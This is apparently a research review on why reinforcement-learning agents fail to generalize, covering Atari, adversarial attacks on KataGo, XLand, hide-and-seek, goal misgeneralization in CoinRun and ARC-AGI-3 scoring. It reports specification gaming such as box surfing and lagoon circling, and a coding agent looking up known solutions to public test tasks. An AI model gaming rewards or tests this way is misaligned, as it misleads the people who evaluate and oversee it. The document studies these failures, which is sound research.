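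Agents that recognized objects were almost unaffected by color changes, but their performance still dropped sharply after most changes to how the game worked. In Freeway, an agent that can locate the cars exactly may still have learned to time its moves only around moving cars.

People, by contrast, mostly scored higher on the altered games. Their clearest loss was in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that people were tired by then, or had learned a safe route that no longer worked. The second explanation would mean that people were memorizing a fixed level too, though they lost less than any of the standard agents.

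More recent work finds the same fragility when something other than the level changes. *Physical Atari* (2026) trained robots on six Atari games for six hours each, then ran the trained policies on a different robot body. Performance was measurably worse in all six games. In Pong, even a tiny difference in timing could greatly reduce performance. More practice on the new body helped. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of Atari designed for fast training and easy editing, still lists failure under small changes as a central problem for reinforcement learning.

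### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

Go has no levels to memorize. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The number of possible positions is enormous, and programs such as KataGo, the strongest one available to the public, learn by playing against themselves. If agents failed to generalize only because they trained on fixed levels, it should be very hard to find positions that KataGo plays badly.

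Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, which worked because KataGo was bad at judging when a ring was in danger.

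The attacking program was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, so KataGo can't have lost because its opponent was stronger. People can also use the trick without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers, defeated KataGo in 2022.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional type caused the weakness. They then trained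 new attackers against each defense.

| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of known attacks (KataGo network from May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| | 4% | 4,096 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searched further ahead, at least for this attacker. The attacker from the final round still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

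KataGo could easily learn to resist an attack by practicing against it, but most of the new attackers succeeded by making a slightly different ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo's failure resembles that of the maze agents that learned 10 mazes perfectly and failed on the eleventh. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as KataGo does would not try the attack. KataGo trained on a huge variety of positions, but they all came from games with one kind of opponent. These tests covered KataGo only up to May 2024, so later versions may have improved.

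### Fixed levels or human design?

Fixed levels are enough to make an agent look far more capable than it is, even when no person designed them. Agents' scores on the mazes and Procgen's fixed sequence, both generated by an algorithm, were just as misleading as their scores on human-made levels.

The Zelda experiments allow a rough comparison of the two causes. Agents that trained on four human-made levels earned 87% of the possible points on those levels and 24% on a fifth, a loss of 63 percentage points even though humans made all five. Agents that trained on generated levels earned 62% on new generated levels and 27% on human-made ones, a loss of 35 points from changing the source. Training on fixed levels therefore led to the larger loss. The smaller loss is not clearly due to human design, because it comes from a mismatch that could arise between any two generators. The exact figures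 are weak evidence, since the experiments used one old game and the first comparison had only one unseen human-made level.

Human design still contributes to poor generalization indirectly. Hand-made levels take a lot of work to make, so a game usually has few of them, which makes them easier to memorize. People also write simple routines for opponents, like the Pong paddle that follows the ball, and agents can come to rely on them. But a human-made game could have thousands of levels, and the same paddle could appear in a generated game.

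Tests outside games are often just as fixed. In Cursor's audit, the coding agent was able to look up known solutions because the tasks were public and did not change. The robots that played Atari had adapted to the quirks of one machine, which were not part of the game's design. A benchmark of real software problems can therefore overstate how well an agent generalizes, just as an Atari game can, if the agent has already practiced on those problems.

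Isolating the effect of human design would take a more careful experiment. Researchers could train one group of agents on 500 human-made levels and another on 500 generated levels of similar difficulty, then test both on new levels of each kind and on some from an unrelated source. If both groups did equally well on the unrelated levels, generalization would depend on the number and variety of training levels rather than on who or what made them. None of these studies had enough human-made levels to run this experiment.

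## Broader training worlds and the wrong goals agents still learn

Agents that train on more varied levels usually play better on new ones. Variety might also help them learn the intended goal, because an agent trained on thousands of situations is less likely to rely on a quirk that only a few of them share. But an agent can learn to navigate levels very well while still pursuing the wrong goal, and some kinds of variety don't correct this.

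### XLand: generating the games as well as the levels

The strongest case for variety comes from XLand, a 3D environment from DeepMind that generates both the layouts and the goals of its games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world, a goal for every player, and the policies of any other players. The worlds contain platforms, ramps and objects such as purple spheres and black cubes. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding an object, standing near one or seeing an opponent. A player earns one point for each time step in which its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute episode. In hide-and-seek, the seeker earns points while it can see the hider, and the hider earns points the rest of the time. With about 200 relations to choose from and nine in each goal, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player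 games.

An agent would learn very little from most of these games because they are too easy or too hard for it. The software tested the agent and a policy that acted at random ten times each on every proposed task. It kept the task for training only if the agent reliably beat the random policy but rarely scored highly, and the random policy did badly. In one comparison, removing this selection cut the agents' scores on their weaker tasks by about 65%.

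The researchers trained five generations of agents, with the best agent of each generation serving as a teacher and opponent for the next. They kept the test games and worlds out of training. The main test combined 1,678 pairings of a game and a world with seven co-players. A second test used 42 tasks written by people, including Capture the Flag.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the main test tasks. The rest turned out to be impossible even for a person, mostly because they required forcing an opponent to hold an object or stand on a particular floor. An agent could earn "some reward" by meeting its goal for only one of 900 time steps, so the final agent's average of 585 points on the hand-written tasks is more informative. That is at least 65% of the best possible score, and the agent achieved it without seeing its reward during play.

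One of the hand-written tasks required the agent to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues can't tell whether it was looking for a hidden ramp or just moving objects around because nothing else had worked. The agent failed on tasks that needed several ramps.

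The agent also failed when a chasm lay between it and its goal. It fell in and stayed there. The training worlds had no places that a player couldn't get out of. XLand's generator varied an enormous number of things, but it kept this protection, which human designers often give players, so the agent had no reason to learn caution.

A task called Stop Rolling shows how the agents' behavior could change with training. The agent earned points while a sphere was off the floor at the bottom of a slope and the agent wasn't holding it. A fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting points while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is much closer to what the task's name suggests. But blocking could also earn points for the rest of the episode, while dropping earned them only for moments at a time, so the better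 agent behaved as intended on a task where doing so earned more points.

### AdA: learning hidden rules by experiment

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, had to discover some of the rules for itself. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules that make objects vanish and new ones appear. A yellow sphere that comes near a black cube might turn into a purple cube, and the software could hide all or part of a rule from the player. AdA got several tries at each task and kept its memory when the world reset between them, so it could experiment on the first try and use what it had found on the next. Its neural network stayed fixed throughout the test.

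The training pool held 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The software favored tasks with high estimated regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on random tasks. Shrinking the pool to 200 million tasks also gave worse results, especially for larger networks.

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and extra tries improved its score on more than 80% of them. They also compared it with people on 30 hand-written tasks. AdA and the people improved with practice at about the same pace. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

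Unlike the earlier agent, AdA received the reward from the previous time step as an input, so it could use its score during the test to find out whether an experiment had worked. Its results show that it could adapt quickly with that feedback, but not how well it would do on a job where it received no reward signal.

People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. The player had to use one object to move another, which hardly ever came up in the generated tasks. Even a pool of 25 billion tasks gave AdA too little practice at this.

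These two projects provide good evidence that training on a broad range of games can produce more capable agents, but much less evidence about how those agents behave. Their main results are scores, which don't show whether an agent earned them in the intended way.

### Worlds generated by learned models

XLand's generator can only produce what its human-written rules allow. A neural network that has learned how an environment behaves could offer a different kind of variety. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) list such networks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* among the ways to train agents in a very wide range of situations. Their examples include Genie, a 2024 model that generates interactive environments, and work by Hafner and colleagues (2025) that used learned world models to master a range of control tasks.

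Learned worlds could easily repeat the regularities in their training data. If every platform game in that data has its prize at the far right, the generated games probably will too. Agents can also exploit a learned world's errors. One agent, trained inside a learned imitation of Doom, found ways to stop the monsters from firing. Whether agents learn better goals in such worlds is still an open question. Abdel Sadek and colleagues raise learned worlds as an option, but their experiments used mazes from hand-written generators.

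### Hide-and-seek and the surfing seekers

Competition can also supply variety, because an improving opponent creates new problems to solve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each time step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team received any reward during that time. No reward depended directly on using the boxes or ramps.

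| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | About 380 million |
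| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | Later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. In the fifth, a seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent that was gripping it. Baker and colleagues describe surfing as one of several ways the agents exploited flaws in the environment. Some hiders also left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

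Surfing was both a clever strategy and an exploit. Dharna and colleagues argue that we should expect this, because optimization produces both discoveries and exploits in the same way. It tries many behaviors and keeps whatever raises the reward, whether or not a designer would approve.

A longer and broader search also has more chances to find something the designers missed. Suppose each episode has a probability q of stumbling on a particular exploit. The chance of finding it at least once in n episodes is

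P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in 100 million, the chance is about 22% after 25 million episodes and 98% after 380 million. Real episodes aren't independent, since agents build on what they have learned, but this can make exploits easier to reach. Surfing would have been of little use until the hiders learned to lock the ramps far from their shelters and the seekers needed another way in.

The agents also went through fewer of the six stages when the environment was less randomized. So the variety that helped them become more inventive probably helped them get as far as surfing too.

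But variety can also make exploits that depend on a particular layout less useful. The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon where targets kept reappearing, and an agent trained on thousands of different courses would have found fewer places to do that. Generated levels should do less to discourage exploits of a flaw in the physics engine, because the flaw is present in every level the engine runs.

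Competition removed some of the benefit of surfing. Surfing lowered the hiders' scores, so they learned to lock the boxes. Opponents have no such reason to stop an exploit that goes against the designer's intentions but doesn't lower their own scores.

The hide-and-seek agents' skills carried over unevenly to five new tasks in the same simulation. After further training on each task, they did slightly better on three of them than agents trained from scratch. But they were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though hiders had spent millions of episodes building shelters.

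No published study appears to have compared rates of specification gaming in human-designed and generated environments using the same agent and task. Shihab and colleagues measured it in both Atari games and grid mazes, but the tasks and their true objectives differed. Generated levels could plausibly remove some exploits and expose others, so their overall effect is hard to guess without such a comparison.

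### A hundred thousand levels with the coin in the same place

Goal misgeneralization can occur without an exploit. Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels, and it learned to run to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. The layouts and obstacles varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved right, jumping at random, collected it in 55.50%, because an agent that runs through a level often bumps into the coin on the way. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from being better at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible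 behind it.

These rates don't transfer directly to the original experiment, because the two teams scored their agents differently. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that treated the coin as invisible, so the coin may have influenced their agent slightly.

More levels of the same kind would not have helped. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, describes a generator that can make as many levels as researchers want but puts every coin at the far right. Call the reward for reaching the coin R_coin, and imagine a second reward, R_end, for reaching the end of the level. On the training levels,

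J_coin(π) = J_end(π)

for essentially any policy π, where J is expected total reward. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end would earn the same amount, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer one over the other. The agent learns whichever is easier.

The usual test for generalization, which uses held-out levels from the same generator, would also miss the problem because those levels have the coin at the end too. Both agents would do equally well on them, so an agent that has learned the wrong goal could have a generalization gap of zero.

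When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the roughly 100,000 training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in testing, and higher shares helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over only the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere.

Adding variety doesn't always fix the problem this easily. In a maze game from the same study by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Variety also has to cover every feature the agent could confuse with the goal. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the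 gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because training hadn't established whether color or shape mattered.

Even identifying the goal an agent has learned can be difficult. Like the A2C agents, the CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic. The critic's reward estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Apparently, the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to go right.

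Langosco and colleagues point out that this failure requires some variety in training. An agent that has memorized a few levels will get stuck or die when something changes, while one trained on many can competently go to the wrong place. Broader training can therefore turn a failure of skill into a failure of goals, which could be worse if the agent can do real damage.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the problem without adding new rewards. Their method used exploration of 50 of the altered levels to infer two possible goals, and a person then chose the right one. After further training on the altered levels, the agent collected the coin 71.7% of the time. Without the person's choice, the agent tried to satisfy both goals and collected the coin 65.4% of the time. These are real improvements, but the method is proprietary to a company where some of the researchers worked, and it needs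 access to the new kind of level before the final test.

### Searching for the levels that tell goals apart

A few unusual levels may be enough to correct an agent's goal, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding them automatically by measuring regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in its usual corner, but high regret when it is somewhere else. A program that searches for high-regret levels should therefore find the ones that expose the wrong goal, even if nobody knows in advance what that goal is.

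They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal falls short on the true goal by more than C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share when the agent is put to use. They assume that real training finds a policy within a small distance ε of the best possible result, with returns running from 0 to 1.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that counts as well trained but, in use, pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls short on the true goal by more than βC. Pursuing the wrong goal loses no return on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so the average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.02, the loss of at most 0.01 is too small to rule the policy out. But if 90% of levels are distinguishing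 in use and C is 0.8, the policy loses more than 0.72 there. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't show that training will produce it.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, which means making the agent's worst-case regret as small as possible:

minimize over π: max over Λ of regret(π, Λ)

Here Λ is any mix of levels. The agent can see which level it is on, so in principle one policy could play every level perfectly and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. In the example, such a policy would lose at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.72.

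The guarantee assumes that the levels the agent meets later belong to the set that training can draw on, and that the search can find the worst ones. If the search is only approximately right, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. The basic proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole level, although a modified version covers agents with a partial view. The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels.

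To test this in practice, the researchers trained agents in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent used keys to open chests, and most training levels had far more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. The test levels had more keys than chests. They varied the share of distinguishing training levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none.

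Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the right behavior in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a safe rule for other games. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less.

The best combination paired ACCEL, which makes new levels by editing promising ones, with an exact calculation of each level's best possible return. It was robust in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But the calculation relied on a program that could solve the mazes, and few real tasks have an equivalent.

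Without that program, the methods used the agent's highest return so far on a level as their estimate of the best possible return. This can badly underestimate regret. Suppose an agent could earn 1.0 on a level but has never earned more than 0.4, and it now earns 0.4 every time. Its true regret is 0.6, but the estimate is zero, so the search moves on. In the key game, agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

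The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were extremely rare. Prioritized Level Replay can repeat only levels it has already drawn, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original training set. A generator that never moves the coin is therefore fixable if another part of the training process can move it.

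Minimax regret does not solve specification gaming, because it treats the reward as correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may be wrong in exactly the rare situations their method seeks out. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon scored higher than finishing the race, so an agent that finished the race would have high regret, and training would push it back toward the lagoon.

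## Games the agent has never seen

Edited and generated levels can prepare an agent for new levels of a game it already plays. A new game is harder, because the agent also has to work out the rules and sometimes the goal. Someone who opens an unfamiliar phone game usually knows what to do within a minute or two. An agent that could do the same couldn't be relying on memorized levels, so its score would be much better evidence of general skill than DQN's score in Breakout.

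Julian Togelius, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle argued in 2026 that success in single games is misleading and that current models fail at games they haven't seen before. The claim about single games is about method, and Togelius made a related one in 2011, when he, Schaul and Schmidhuber proposed sampling games from a large space. A better model can make the claim about unseen games false within months.

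Researchers who accept both claims still have to decide where the new games should come from.

### The case for games that people enjoy

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing agents on all the games that people could make for other people. They reason that humans and many other animals prepare for real challenges through play, and that people build games as small versions of real activities, from planning a war to reading a rival's intentions. People pass on the games they can learn and enjoy. Together, the possible human games should therefore exercise nearly every skill a person needs, and an agent that could learn any of them as quickly as a person would have those skills too.

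They contrast this with sampling from all possible tasks, most of which would be games that nobody would build or want to play. Limiting the sample to human games is reasonable if the aim is to measure human-like intelligence. But it also favors games people enjoy, and few of those have an unclear goal, feedback that takes six months to arrive, or a single mistake that ruins somebody else's work. An agent with a real job may face all three.

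The filtering is easy to see in the 100 games the team built. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, kept popular ones with average ratings above 4.5 out of 5, and had a language model select those that were playable within a few minutes, had a measurable score and needed little specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each game, which human players helped to correct. Every version had to include scoring and more than one level. The games therefore vary in their rules and subjects, but they all have a visible score by design, and a two-minute game leaves little room for lasting damage.

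The researchers had 106 people each play ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game after each second to let them choose their actions for the next second. It also gave them a description of the game and a scratchpad for notes.

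With the median human score in each game set to 100, the best model averaged 8.5. This is a geometric mean,

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

where s is the model's score in each game and anything below 1 counts as 1. A geometric mean punishes total failures heavily. If a model scored 1 in 35 games and 20 in the other 65, its ordinary average would be about 13 but its geometric mean would be 20^0.65, or about 7. The real scores had roughly this shape. Models got almost nowhere in 30–40% of the games, and in most of the others they reached 10–30% of the human median.

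The pauses may have hurt the models, since an agent that commits to a second of actions can't react to anything during that second. Slow reactions are a less convincing explanation for the models' worst results, which came in games that required memory, planning and learning how an unfamiliar world works. The games also may not have been entirely new to the models. They are based on some of the most popular games on sale, and the models' training data may have included a lot about those originals.

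### Games that a program writes

Generated games avoid or at least reduce that problem. GVGAI-LLM, a 2025 benchmark, describes arcade games in a short rule language, so researchers can write new games and levels quickly. The model receives each screen as a grid of text characters. Models of the time made persistent mistakes in spatial reasoning and basic planning.

In gg-bench, also from 2025, a language model invents two-player games and writes the code for them. Reinforcement learning agents learn each game by playing against themselves, then serve as opponents for the language models being tested. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games against these opponents, while models trained to reason at length, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31–36%. These win rates are hard to interpret without human results for comparison, because they depend on how well the opponents learned each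 game.

In *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 puzzle games, each with its own mechanics, level generator and solver. Claude Opus 5.5 then solved all 112 levels it played. No person has played the games, and as with any benchmark that the same model writes and solves, the model might find them unusually natural. I therefore expect a game by an unrelated author to be a tougher test.

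### How ARC-AGI-3 counts

ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of these difficulties because people designed and tested its games, and 110 of the 135 are private. The 25 public games are demonstrations. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 55 and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent gets no instructions and sees only the screen and the number of the level it has reached. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that the agent cannot see its score, so it lacks the frequent points that help agents in most Atari games. The games still start gently and failure is still harmless. Some even have an undo button.

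The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level that it finishes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent scores (10 / 20)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous for an agent that was only trying things until something worked. In official tests the software stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is about 4%.

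Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An agent that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays.

An agent can also earn a little extra by beating the human baseline, but the published formulas differ on how much. *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.15² = 1.3225. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. The second order is almost certainly the one in use, because the text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the highest level score, ARC Prize's documentation gives a maximum of 1.15, and its April 2026 changelog records a rise in the level cap from 100% to 115%.

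Whether the cap applies before or after squaring matters only when an agent is fast on some levels and slow on others. Suppose it easily beats the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but needs 25% more actions than the baseline on the last, which earns it 0.64. If the cap applies after squaring, its game score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.64) / 15 = 98%. If the cap applies before squaring, the score is 109.5%, which the separate limit on game scores reduces to 100%.

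A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person achieves. The baseline for a level is the median among the testers who finished it, so those who gave up don't affect it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human attempts at the public games. Players solved the whole game in 145 of them. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

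This system counts only moves in the game as actions, so it doesn't penalize thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers around $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The figures below combine ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores for the most recent models from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning.

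| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the adapter is the likely one, given the model's lower standard score.)

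GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. That looks much more like learning a game than trial and error.

Systems that anyone can download have improved too. The winning entry in a summer 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% on three hidden games, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. Entries in the 2026 competition had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model compressed to fit on a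 single graphics card. The entry's agents tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

These results make the claim that models fail at new games out of date, at least for the strongest models and for turn-based puzzles of this kind. In April 2026, ARC-AGI-3's own designers wrote that AI reasoning was still tied to domains where a model had plenty of knowledge and exact feedback, and that highly efficient adaptation was well out of reach. But five months later, a model was adapting more efficiently than most of their testers in games without words, familiar symbols or a visible score.

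The new scores don't weaken the argument against judging an agent by a single game, since its supporters had asked for roughly this kind of test, with 55 unfamiliar games. The scores also don't settle how the latest models would do on the fast-moving games that Ying and colleagues built. Many current models still do badly. In autumn 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, although it solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, an older set of non-interactive puzzles.

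### What the harness hid

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores came from the same model on the same games. With the standard harness, more reasoning raised its score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at every effort level from medium up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its maximum-effort score in the standard harness.

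TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, after Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a 64 × 64 screen takes 4,096 characters, so the limit allows about 42 screens, and a long game can easily take more moves than that.

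OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens, the units of text a model writes.

A game test can therefore underestimate an agent's ability as well as overestimate it. Sol scored low in large part because it kept losing its memory of the game it was playing, though the score seemed to show that it couldn't learn a new game. A person who had to start every turn with only a few notes would probably do badly too.

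OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted part of its argument. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

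### Harnesses built for the test

Chollet's distinction matters because a custom harness can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had seen so far, and plan their moves inside it. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced all three of these scores on the 25 public games:

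| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | 95.4% |

Schema had some advantages over the human testers. If it scored below 80 on a game, the team reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, whereas each person got one attempt. Anyone designing a harness could also see the public games. ARC Prize showed how little a public score can mean by releasing a program that gets 100% on all 25 games by replaying human moves.

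ARC Prize tested whether custom harnesses carry over to other games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then ran those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let it search its past observations with Python code. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

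The designers concluded that success on games a harness was built for does not carry over to unseen ones. Their example only partly supports this, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% shows a harness carrying over to a new game. BP35 was also much harder for people, with two of 14 players solving it, compared with six of 12 for TR87. The evidence fits a harness that helps with some new games and fails on others. The TR87 result also shows that the model could read the screens and choose legal moves well enough to win, so its zero in that game without the harness did not measure what it could do.

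### Training on lookalikes

A model can also prepare for unseen games by practicing on thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could do this for the earlier puzzle tests. The company would have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that little in the private test would be unfamiliar to the model.

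ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle made of plain numbers, referred to the colors that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC or its colors. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much that material raised its score.

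The same could have happened with the games. *Continual-ARC* shows that a language model can write new games on ARC Prize's engine, along with solvers that check the answers. People outside OpenAI can't inspect what GPT-6 Astra was trained on, so they can't rule out that similar games contributed to its result. Making the private games different from the public ones helps, but all 135 share the same grid, a few controls and rules about what designers may include.

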